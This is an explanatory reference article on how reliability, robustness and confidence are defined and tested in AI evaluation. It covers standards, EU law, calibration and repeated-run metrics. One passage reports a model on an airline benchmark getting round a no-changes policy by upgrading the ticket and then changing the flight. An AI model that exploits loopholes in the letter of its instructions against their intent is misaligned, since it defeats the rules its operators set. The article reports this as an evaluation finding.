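# Reliability, confidence and robustness in AI evaluation: what the words mean and how each is tested

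## Three properties meant to show that a model behaves as expected

Reliability, robustness and confidence are three properties that developers, standards bodies and researchers cite as reasons to think an AI model behaves as expected. Although the words overlap in ordinary speech, each property needs its own kind of test in evaluation, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Reliability is, roughly, doing the required job without failing over some period of use. Robustness is maintaining performance when something changes. Confidence is most often a number, given with an answer, that estimates the chance that the answer is correct, but evaluators also use the word for how sure they are of an explanation and for how strong their own evidence is.

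### What a model takes in and gives out

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Developers run it over a large set of examples, the training data, and adjust its internal numbers until it turns inputs into useful outputs. For example, a bank might screen loan applications with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Its inputs are facts about the applicant, called features, such as income, existing debt, years in the current job and the sum requested. It outputs one of two labels, "likely to repay" or "likely to default". Most classifiers can also give a confidence score with the label, such as 0.9. The bank may also want an explanation. A common form is a feature attribution, which scores each feature by its contribution to the output. For one rejected applicant, existing debt might contribute most to the label "likely to default", and years in the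 job very little.

A telephone company might use a language model to handle billing disputes. The input is the customer's message, along with the account records and refund policy that the company lets the model read. The output is a reply and sometimes an action, such as a refund. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the billing dispute as an example of a task that can run over several turns of conversation, so a tester has to decide where the task starts and stops and how to count a customer who gives up halfway. The loan classifier's task is easier to define because each application gets one label, but the bank can't check that label until it learns whether the borrower repays, which takes months or years, and it never finds out for the people it turned away.

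Accuracy is the share of examples on which a model gives the correct output. Evaluators measure it on a test set, which is a set of examples with known answers that developers keep out of the training data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that accuracy describes performance on one fixed dataset, which may not resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

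A language model's outputs also vary from run to run, whereas a typical loan classifier gives the same application the same label every time. The language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and, at the usual settings, picks among them at random, so the same complaint may bring a refund on one attempt and a refusal on the next.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input or to operating conditions that should leave the right answer known. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". They also reorder the fields in a database and make software tools time out. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence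 ethics and safety*, an Alan Turing Institute guide for public-sector projects, says this is a danger because most models learn from historical data and do not update after training. A classifier that learned from loans made while interest rates were low may misjudge applicants once rates rise.

### Whose expectation counts

"Behaves as expected" is unclear about whose expectations count. Leslie defines a system as reliable when it "behaves exactly as its designers intended and anticipated". The guide then adds that a reliable system adheres to the specifications it was programmed to carry out, as though the two were equivalent. They often are, but designers can intend something that they failed to write into the specification.

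Israelsen and Ahmed (2019), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, call a user's expectations the "intent frame", meaning the goals, plans and constraints the user has in mind when handing a task to a machine. In their view, the user cares less about exactly how the machine does the task than about whether it can do it within that frame.

An airline test shows how the answers can differ. It is part of τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra in which a model plays a customer-service worker who follows a written policy and talks to a simulated customer. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, describes what the model did when customers asked for such a change. Sometimes it cancelled the booking and made a new one. Sometimes it used a rule that lets any passenger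 change cabin. It upgraded the ticket first and then moved the flight, which the policy allows for the higher class. The customer got the new flight at extra cost. The model had kept to the letter of the policy, but the correct response under the benchmark's grading was an outright refusal, so the result was marked as a failure.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", while the system card treats the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every path to a modification, the model stopped looking for one, which suggests that the policy's original wording was at least partly responsible for the gap.

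Scores also depend on what behaviour the test treats as expected. Anthropic prepared a corrected version of the airline tasks, which fixed the loopholes and several other faults in set-up and grading. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the corrected ones, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% and 77.4%. The corrections therefore widened the gap between the two models from 0.1 to 10.4 points. Other benchmarks have similar faults. A Princeton page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes a version of the predecessor test that keeps only 26 of 50 tasks. It drops some of the others because their answer keys contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade.

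For the billing assistant, the candidates are what the company's designers had in mind, what the refund policy states, and what a customer with a wrong bill wants. A written requirement like the policy is usually the most practical standard for a tester because two people can check a result against the same text, but any mistakes in the text carry over into the test results.

Israelsen and Ahmed focus on the person who relies on the system. They study "algorithmic assurances", parts of a system's operation that designers build to calibrate user trust, which can mean lowering it as well as raising it. They call these assurances "soft" to distinguish them from the "hard" assurances of formal verification, which are structured evidence on whether a system works according to its design specification. For example, a confidence score on a loan officer's screen is a soft assurance, while a file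 of test results that the bank submits for certification is a hard one.

Israelsen and Ahmed want a soft assurance to help people use a system appropriately and avoid misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (relying on it too little) and abuse (deploying it where it does not belong). They advise designers to aim at what people do with a system, which an observer can measure, and to be wary of what people report feeling about it. In one experiment they cite, feedback on a system's performance tended to raise the trust that users reported, but their behaviour did not match. Behaviour alone is not enough to judge an assurance, though. A display can persuade a loan officer to follow the classifier without good evidence behind it, so evaluators first have to answer the hard question of whether the number is right.

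### The working definitions and their origins

Reliability means performing as required, without failure, over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. This engineering definition follows *reliability* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. The entry adds that the amount of use can be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance, and that the units should always be clear. IEEE's *Reliability Engineering* dates the discipline to the years after the Second World War, when military electronics kept failing. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* names the vacuum tube as the main cause of these failures.

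Software does not wear out. As Zhao explains, a fault in an unchanging, deterministic program produces the same failure whenever the same input arrives in the same state. An assessor does not know which inputs trigger failures or which inputs users will send. Two people can run identical software and see very different failure rates because they send it different inputs. An operational profile lists the demands a system meets in use and how often each occurs, and a reliability figure holds only for the profile it is based on.

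Robustness is the degree to which a chosen property, usually accuracy, stays stable when a specified condition changes. The term comes partly from statistics. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, the statistician George Box recalls that his 1953 paper was the first to use "robust" for a method insensitive to violated assumptions. He had found that tests comparing averages tolerate oddly shaped data far better than tests comparing variances. The term also comes from software engineering, where a standard glossary quoted in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The same survey turns this into a measurement for machine learning by comparing a system's correctness before and after perturbing some component, such as the data.

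A claim of robustness needs to specify both parts of the definition. The loan classifier might keep its accuracy when someone rounds every income to the nearest hundred but lose it in a recession. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) also refers to performance under "specified changes" to the input, and distinguishes changes that an attacker designs to mislead a model from changes that arise without an attacker.

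Prediction confidence is a number that estimates the chance that an output is correct. The practice of checking such numbers developed in weather forecasting. Historians long credited W. E. Cooke's work of 1906 with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts, until earlier precedents came to light (Murphy, 1998, *The early history of probability forecasts*). At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored rain forecasts that carried what he called a "probability or confidence statement". In one series of 85 forecasts, it rained about half the time when the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more. Those forecasts were poorly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are correct, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct.

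These are working definitions, and published texts depart from them, sometimes without notice.

### The model, the explanation and the evidence

"Confidence" may describe the model, an explanation of the model, or the evidence someone has gathered. The loan classifier can illustrate all three.

| What the claim is about | Example | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs (prediction confidence) | "This applicant will repay: 90%." | Only 70% of applicants with that score repay. |
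| An explanation (explanation confidence) | "We are 90% certain that existing debt drove this rejection." | The classifier relied mainly on the applicant's postcode. |
| The evidence (statistical confidence) | "We are 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%." | The test applications were unlike the bank's real ones. |

An explanation can fail even when the prediction is right. For example, an applicant may default as the label indicated, but for reasons the feature attribution missed. The evidence about a model can also change while the model stays the same. For reliability, Zhao distinguishes the probability of failure, which describes the service, from confidence in an estimated bound, which describes the assessment. Suppose a tester gives the billing assistant 100 disputes, drawn at random from real use and graded without error, and it handles all of them properly. The tester can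 then claim with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on fewer than about 3% of disputes. If it handled 1,000 disputes without a failure, the limit would be about 0.3%. The assistant is no better in the second case, and the 95% in both claims doesn't measure how often its answers are correct.

### How the properties come apart

A system is consistent if it gives the same result each time it repeats a task under the same conditions, even if that result is wrong. A billing assistant that wrongly refuses every refund for a duplicate charge is therefore perfectly consistent. The measure used by Rabanser and colleagues gives the highest score both to tasks that a system always completes and to tasks that it always fails. Consistent failure can be useful in practice because the company can send all duplicate charges to human staff. If the assistant had the same overall error rate but no pattern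 to its errors, the company wouldn't know which cases to send.

A model can also be well calibrated and perform poorly. A loan classifier that is right on 60% of applications and reports 60% confidence on every one is well calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which labels to trust because they are all the same. The degree to which confidence scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones is a separate quality, called discrimination. Similarly, a classifier that labels every applicant "likely to repay" passes any test of robustness to changed inputs, because no perturbation can alter its answers, but it is worthless for screening.

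The gap between accuracy and reliability is less obvious and probably more common. Suppose the billing assistant correctly settles 98% of duplicate charges and 70% of disputes over roaming fees. Its accuracy is about 95% on a test set with nine duplicate charges for every roaming dispute. If customers bring the two kinds in equal numbers, its success rate in use is 84%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks. The difference grows over ten independent cases, where that probability is about 61% with the test set's mix and about 17% with the customers' mix.

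Rabanser and colleagues found a similar divergence in real systems when they tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose markedly over 24 months of releases, but the study's overall reliability score barely improved. That score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of confidence scores, so it covers more than reliability in the engineering sense. They leave out safety, meaning limits on the harm that failures do, because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well on average.

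## Finding out which definition a text is using

Two documents can define "reliable" differently and each correctly call a model reliable by its own definition. A reader who assumes the definitions are the same may think the model passed tests that nobody ran. Some definitions require correct results, while others require only consistent ones. Published definitions also differ on whether robustness is part of reliability or reliability is part of robustness.

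### Published definitions side by side

The oldest definitions come from general software engineering. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) compares the *Shorter Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines "robust" as "not readily damaged or weakened", with two programming handbooks, Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* and Bertrand Meyer's *Object-Oriented Software Construction*. A widely used 2004 paper by Algirdas Avizienis and three co-authors treats reliability and robustness as aspects of dependability, roughly the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust.

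The main international definitions for AI come from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, which publish jointly. Their technical report TR 24028 (2020) surveys trustworthiness in AI. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines the terms used in their other AI standards. ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), lists qualities that a buyer can specify and a tester can measure. Wang, Ai and colleagues compared these and other standards in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) and concluded that the relationship between robustness and reliability is still not fully understood.

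The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own voluntary guide, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, offers developers and auditors a catalogue of checks. Of two surveys of research on trustworthy AI, *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (Wu, Li and Bouvry, 2023) defines both words, while *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) leaves reliability off its list of requirements.

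| Source | Reliability | Robustness | How the two relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McConnell | Performing requested functions under stated conditions whenever required, with a long average time between failures | Continuing to function despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions | Separate |
| Meyer | Correctness and robustness together | Reacting appropriately to abnormal conditions | Robustness inside reliability |
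| Avizienis and co-authors | Continuity of correct service | Dependability when faults come from outside the system | Separate aspects of dependability |
| TR 24028, as Wang and colleagues report it | One of several attributes that robustness covers | For classifiers: correctly classifying known inputs and inputs not far from them | Reliability inside robustness |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Consistent intended behaviour and results | Maintaining performance under any circumstances (wording of the 2021 draft) | Separate headings under trustworthiness |
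| ISO/IEC 25059 | Performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified time (from the general software model) | Maintaining functional correctness under any circumstances | Robustness inside reliability |
| NIST | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances | Robustness discussed under the heading "valid and reliable" |
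| Poretschkin and colleagues | Umbrella term for five aspects of quality | Accurate processing of corrupted or manipulated inputs | Robustness inside reliability |
| Wu and colleagues | Consistent performance under known, standard conditions | Normal function under a broad range of conditions, including unexpected ones | Separate |
| Kowald and colleagues | Not among the six requirements | Sustaining performance, including in unexpected circumstances | Robustness paired with accuracy |

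Small differences in wording can change which systems qualify. McConnell's definition requires a robust program to continue to function. The software-engineering definition quoted earlier, also listed in SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, requires it to function correctly. A billing assistant that answers every garbled message with a wrong refund meets only McConnell's definition.

The ISO/IEC 22989 definition of reliability, "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", has a different gap, since it leaves out the amount of use and the conditions. The phrase comes from an information security vocabulary. Electropedia, an online vocabulary, also has it in an entry for the Internet of Things, but contains the engineering definition as well. An Indian standards text from BIS quotes the short definition and then adds a second term, "reliability level", for failure-free operation over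 a specified period. Without such an addition, calling a model reliable in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989 does not specify a failure rate or the period it covers.

### Whether one property contains the other

ISO/IEC 25059 classifies robustness as a new sub-characteristic of reliability, alongside older ones such as availability and fault tolerance. Another standard, on neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023), does the same. Wang and colleagues find this reasonable because an AI system's function is hard to specify completely, so assuring its reliability has to cover conditions that the specification missed.

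TR 24028 has the opposite arrangement, in which robustness includes resilience, reliability and possibly more. This is also defensible, because a system that keeps performing under any circumstances must also keep performing under ordinary ones. But if both arrangements were right, each property would include the other and the two words would mean the same thing.

Wang and colleagues worked from drafts of ISO/IEC 22989 and 25059, which differ from the published editions. In the draft of 25059, a robust system maintained its "level of performance". In the published standard, it maintains its "level of functional correctness", meaning that it gives correct results with the needed precision. This matters to a tester because "performance" could include speed. A billing assistant that slows down under heavy traffic but still settles every dispute correctly has lost performance in that sense, while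 its functional correctness is unchanged.

The published 25059 still places robustness under reliability, but its list of circumstances that a robust system must withstand includes "environmental conditions encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability". Reliability is therefore both the category that contains robustness and one of those circumstances. The phrase closely resembles the sentence in TR 24028 about what robustness encompasses, and is probably left over from it.

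Wang and colleagues found that the 2021 draft of ISO/IEC 22989 treated reliability as part of robustness. The published edition gives each term its own clause under the heading of trustworthiness, so its arrangement puts neither inside the other. Citations of these standards should therefore give the edition as well as the number. The ISO catalogue (ISO, 2023) already lists ISO/IEC 25059 for revision, with a new edition at the draft stage.

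Under the working definitions in this reference, neither reliability nor robustness implies the other. Reliability holds under stated conditions, so a reliable system has to cope with misspelt messages and software timeouts only if those conditions include them. Otherwise, it can be reliable without being robust to either. Robustness is stability, so a system can be robust even if its accuracy is consistently poor.

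Readers go wrong when they interpret a claim using another scheme's definition. Suppose a vendor tests a loan classifier on ordinary applications and calls it reliable under Wu and colleagues' definition, which covers known, standard conditions. A bank that works with ISO/IEC 25059, which treats robustness as part of reliability, may infer that the vendor also tested robustness, and may skip its own tests on damaged records or on applicants from a new region. The reverse error is less serious, because a bank that reads a broad claim narrowly will only repeat tests that the vendor has already done.

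The same thing can happen with "robust". A vendor changes each application slightly, finds that the labels rarely change, and reports a robust classifier. A reader who follows TR 24028 may conclude that the classifier is also reliable. But the classifier that labels everyone "likely to repay" would get a perfect score on the vendor's test. In a draft standard on testing neural networks, ISO/IEC call what the vendor measured "stability" and define it as the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations, with no requirement that the output be right.

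Readers can also misread a failed robustness test. Under ISO/IEC 25059, the failure is a shortfall in reliability, but under the scheme of Wu and colleagues it doesn't show how the system performs in standard conditions, and a bank might reasonably keep using it there. Under NIST's framework, a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings, a requirement that most of the others omit. A stable accuracy score is not evidence that a system meets this requirement.

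### The Fraunhofer catalogue's broad sense of reliability

Poretschkin and colleagues divide reliability into five "risk areas", each with its own criteria and tests. The assessor first describes the application domain, which is the range of inputs that the system should expect in operation and process correctly. For the loan classifier, the risk areas would cover roughly these cases:

- **Standard cases:** the classifier mislabels an ordinary, complete application.
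- **Robustness:** an application has a damaged or manipulated field, but the classifier should still get it right.
- **Intercepting errors:** a company applies for a loan, although the bank built the classifier for individuals, and the software should detect this and not give a label.
- **Uncertainty estimation:** the confidence score is unrealistic, unusable or missing.
- **Control of dynamics:** accuracy falls after deployment because the economy changes or because the model keeps learning.

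The catalogue sets no universal pass marks because a threshold suited to one application would be too low or too restrictive for another. Developers have to choose their own metrics, write down a target range for each and justify both in light of the damage a wrong output could do. The catalogue grades the damage a malfunction could cause as a "protection requirement", and gives automated credit lending as an example of a high one. The grade for reliability can never be low because, Poretschkin and colleagues reason, if wrong outputs did no harm, a program producing random outputs could replace the system.

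This scheme is thorough, but its results are easy to misread. The catalogue lists ordinary measures such as accuracy under "quantification of reliability", so a "reliability" figure from such an assessment may be the share of correct answers on a test set, not tied to any amount of use. The catalogue also includes uncertainty estimation, so a classifier without usable confidence scores falls short on reliability in its sense. The same classifier could still meet the engineering definition, which doesn't require a system to report confidence. The overall reliability score of Rabanser and colleagues is similarly broad.

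The catalogue is also not quite consistent about robustness. Its overview describes it as outputs staying consistent after small changes in the input, while the detailed chapter is about inputs that the system should process accurately. An assessor should follow the detailed chapter, because a system can give the same wrong output before and after a change.

### Confidence as an umbrella term

In *Confident AI*, Davis (2022) distinguishes "internal" confidence, which belongs to the algorithm, from "external" confidence, which belongs to the user. Davis proposes the title phrase for systems that deserve both, and sets out four tenets for them. The motivating case is a US Air Force target-classification program that was right about 25% of the time but reported confidence of about 90%.

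*Repeatability* concerns the training of a model. Training starts from random values, so two runs of the same procedure produce models with different accuracy. In Davis's example, runs that average 85% with a standard deviation of one percentage point could yield anything from 82% to 88%. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one method beats another by a point. Davis advises training each model many times and applying a statistical test to the results, and used 15 runs per model in earlier work. In this report's terms, repeatability is about statistical confidence. It differs from consistency, which concerns one finished model repeating the same task.

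*Believability* is Davis's name for calibration. *Sufficiency* covers what a system should do when its score is too low to act on. It can decline to answer or give a less specific answer in which it has more confidence. In one hypothetical example, a vehicle classifier has 61% confidence in "Toyota sedan", 84% in "sedan" and 98% in "car". If the task requires at least 90%, the output is "car". *Adaptability* means monitoring a deployed model and updating it when the data change (distribution shift).

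The tenets work well as a design checklist, and Davis explains how each supports the others. But a buyer would learn very little from the label "confident" on a finished product. A model can have well-calibrated scores and no plan for updates, or come from a method with excellent statistics over 15 training runs and still report 90% confidence when it is right a quarter of the time. Work on explanations adds two more meanings of confidence.

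The word "reliability" also appears in discussions of calibration. Davis writes that internal confidence provides "reliability in the results", and researchers call the standard plot for checking calibration a "reliability diagram". The plot compares stated confidence with the share of correct answers. It does not show how long a system runs without failing.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include software for judging a person's creditworthiness, such as the bank's loan classifier. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises the requirements in Article 15. A system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle, but reliability is not one of the named properties. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors,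 faults and inconsistencies. If it continues to learn after sale, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

Tamponi and colleagues object that the article provides no metrics or thresholds, so a provider can't tell what to demonstrate. According to the Act, measurement methods are still missing, and the European Commission is to encourage their development. The gap is meant to be filled by "harmonised standards", which are European technical standards that providers may choose to follow. If a provider follows them, the authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standards cover, which is called a presumption of conformity.

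Tamponi and colleagues argue that the standards available in November 2025 did not do this job. The only robustness standard that Europe had adopted gave an overview of methods for neural networks, and it described robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No system meets that description if it is taken literally, and no finite set of tests could confirm that one did. Tamponi and colleagues propose splitting the question into "robustness of what" (which aspect of performance has to hold) and "robustness to what" (which changes it has to withstand). General standards would then define the shared terms, and standards for each domain would list the changes that matter there.

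The European Commission's research centre had recommended using sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary and otherwise relying on a small number of general requirements that would still be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues call that combination hardly feasible. The Fraunhofer catalogue suggests that it may be more feasible than they think. The catalogue covers every sector and sets no thresholds, but it requires each developer to write down the expected inputs, the metric and the target range. A general standard could require at least that much, although developers might still choose targets that were too easy.

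The Act also doesn't match existing definitions well. Article 15 requires resilience to faults, but ISO/IEC 25059 puts hardware and software faults under fault tolerance, a sub-characteristic separate from robustness. The Act's paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to mislead a model, while 25059 lists adversarial inputs under robustness. A provider could therefore pass a robustness test based on 25059 and still have a gap under Article 15, or do work under one heading that a regulator looks for under another.

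The standards are late. European standards bodies accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. By November 2025 they expected to finish in early 2026, according to Tamponi and colleagues, who counted 15 published standards and 25 activities in progress. The published ones include ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) and ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024), which reproduce the international texts unchanged. Adopting a standard this way doesn't create a presumption of conformity until the EU also publishes a reference to it in its *Official Journal*.

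The start dates of the obligations have also been unsettled. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the obligations to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Anyone relying on a claim of compliance in late 2026 should check the date in the text currently in force and ask which standard the provider followed.

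### Five questions to ask of a claim

The definitions disagree, but a reader can usually find out what a particular claim means without settling which definition is best. Five questions cover most of the differences:

1. **What object does the claim describe?** It may be a model, a product that combines a model with other software, an explanation, or the evidence from a test.
2. **What has to stay constant or correct?** An unchanged output is a weaker requirement than a correct one, and a claim may concern speed or confidence scores instead.
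3. **What may vary?** Candidates include the wording of a request, the quality of the data, the population of users, an attacker's efforts, and nothing at all except chance.
4. **Over which uses does the claim hold?** A good answer names the tasks, their mix and an amount of use.
5. **Who judges failure?** It could be an answer key, the developer, the customer or a regulator.

The second and third questions correspond to the "of what" and "to what" of Tamponi and colleagues. They also stress the question of how large a drop in performance is tolerable, which appears in the philosophical account of robustness they draw on. A reader can treat this as part of the fifth question, since whoever judges failure has to decide how large a drop counts as failure.

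When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it claimed that the model can operate "more reliably in larger codebases" than its predecessor. A codebase is all the source files for a piece of software. The table applies the questions to that claim and, for comparison, to Claude Opus 4.5's score of 87.8% on the corrected airline tasks.

| Question | "More reliably in larger codebases" | 87.8% on the corrected airline tasks |
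|---|---|---|
| What object? | Claude Opus 4.6, with no indication of which coding tool it runs in | Claude Opus 4.5, with the airline policy and tools that the benchmark supplies |
| What stays constant or correct? | Not stated; it could be passing tests, finishing the task or leaving other code unbroken | The outcome that the benchmark's grading counts as correct |
| What may vary? | The size of the codebase, with no sizes given | The customer's request, from task to task |
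| Over which uses? | Programming, with no list of tasks | Simulated airline customer service under one policy |
| Who judges failure? | Not stated | The benchmark's answer key, after Anthropic's corrections |

The sentence about codebases partly answers the first question and gives only a direction for the third. Because it is a comparison, it would be true even if both models failed often and the newer one failed slightly less. Benchmark results elsewhere in an announcement can supply some of the missing details, but only if the developer says which result supports which sentence. A fuller version that a customer could check might be that the model, in a named coding tool, fixes bugs drawn at random from projects of over a million lines, and that its fixes pass each project's own tests more often than its predecessor's do.

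The airline score has an answer in every row, but none of the answers cover real customers, other policies or repeated attempts at the same task. The score therefore can't support a general claim that the model is reliable. It is an accuracy figure, and a reader can see that from the questions without knowing which definition of reliability Anthropic prefers.

### When loose usage does harm

Loose usage often causes few problems among people who share a test. Researchers who compare models on RobustBench, a benchmark for resistance to adversarial inputs, know what "robust" means there because the benchmark standardises the evaluation. Repeating a formal definition in every paper would mostly just make the papers longer. Formal definitions are also hard to obtain. Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright restricts access to the standards, so researchers often rely on their own definitions.

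But a research field is often too large to count as one community in this sense. In computer vision, according to Tamponi and colleagues, people have used "robustness" to mean resistance to attack, coping with natural damage to images, generalising to new domains, and performance on held-out test data, which is just accuracy.

Mistaking one definition for another does more harm when a claim reaches someone who doesn't know the test behind it. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical imaging studies that appear similar but test robustness differently. Both use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease, and both measure robustness by how much the model's ability to separate diseased from healthy cases falls under test. In the kidney cancer study, researchers subjected the model to six kinds of adversarial attack at several strengths. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained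 a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States.

Each choice makes sense for its setting, and specialists who read the methods would not confuse the two. But a hospital's purchasing department may see only the word "robust" in two brochures, and could buy the tuberculosis model believing, without evidence, that someone has tested it against tampering. One more sentence in the brochure, on what the researchers changed and what they measured, would prevent this mistake.

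## Testing reliability with repeated runs and representative tasks

People use "reliability" for the results of two different tests. In one, testers give a model the same tasks several times and count the tasks it completes every time. In the other, they sample tasks in the proportions that users bring them and estimate how often the model will fail. The test with representative tasks fits the engineering definition of reliability, but many recent benchmarks use repeated runs, which require no data about users.

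### Success on one try, on some try and on every try

Suppose a tester gives the billing assistant the same dispute six times, starting afresh each time, and the assistant settles it correctly four times. Its success rate on a single try is 4/6, or 67%. From the same runs, the tester can also estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

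To estimate them for k = 2, imagine picking two of the six runs at random. The first pick is a success with probability 4/6. Three successes then remain among five runs, so the next pick is also a success with probability 3/5. Multiplying these gives a pass^2 of 40%. Both picks are failures with probability 2/6 × 1/5, or about 7%, so pass@2 is 93%. In general, for c successes in n runs:

- pass^k = c/n × (c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)
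- pass@k = 1 − (n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)

The tester calculates pass@k and pass^k for each task and averages each over all tasks. The two are equal at k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Some testers use the shortcut (c/n)^k for pass^k, which gives 44% in the example and tends to overestimate the true value.

Mark Chen and colleagues used pass@k in 2021 to evaluate computer programs written by models. It suits tasks where a check, such as a program's tests, can pick out a good attempt. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. A customer usually gets one attempt and can't pick the best of several.

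Two models with the same accuracy can have very different results over repeated runs. For example, one model might always solve the same half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while another solves each task half the time.

| | Always solves the same half | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one try | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 94% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 6% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

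Real models can differ almost this much. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or granting an employee access to software. Each model tried each task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. But GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and had mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks every time, failed 31 every time, and had mixed results on 408.

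The last row of the table gives a score for consistency alone. A task with success rate p scores (2p − 1)², which is the chance that two runs of the task agree minus the chance that they disagree. Outcome consistency is the mean of these scores over all tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use a score of this kind.

This kind of consistency score is hard to interpret without the accuracy. A system that always fails gets a perfect 1, while a billing assistant that settles each dispute in nine out of ten runs gets only 0.64.

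Using few runs also inflates the score. A model with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0, but if the tester runs each task only twice, the two runs agree half the time by chance, and the average score is 0.5. With K runs, this model's expected score is 1/K, which is still 0.2 for five runs. The tester can correct the bias by replacing the measured score S with (KS − 1)/(K − 1).

### Humanity's First Exam

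*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used repeated testing on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. The benchmark, which the Google team published in November, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team uses "reliability" to mean consistently correct output and does not specify an amount of use.

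The team started with popular social media posts about elementary AI errors, expanded them into a pilot set and identified 23 basic skills that such questions test. It then wrote new questions for each skill. It kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers agreed that it was simple and relatable and that a failure would be shocking. Because of this selection, the prompts are not a random sample of easy questions.

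This produced 321 "seed" prompts. For each seed, the team wrote variants with changed names, order or layout, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. The team dropped six seeds because it could not find four such variants for them. Four people then attempted each of the remaining 315 seeds without tools. The team discarded 64 families (a seed and its variants) because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed, and another 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. Finally, it cut one variant from each surviving family.

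The team ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers. The main measure is the probability that a model succeeds on all 16 draws, four for each of the four prompts in a family. The team calculates pass^4 for each prompt from its six runs and multiplies the four results. Under this severe standard, one wrong answer in a family's 24 runs gives that prompt a pass^4 of 1/3 and the whole family a score of 33%.

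| Model | One try | Four of four on the same prompt | All 16 draws across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when a model must pass all 16 draws in a family. Much of the increase is arithmetic, because small error rates compound over 16 draws.

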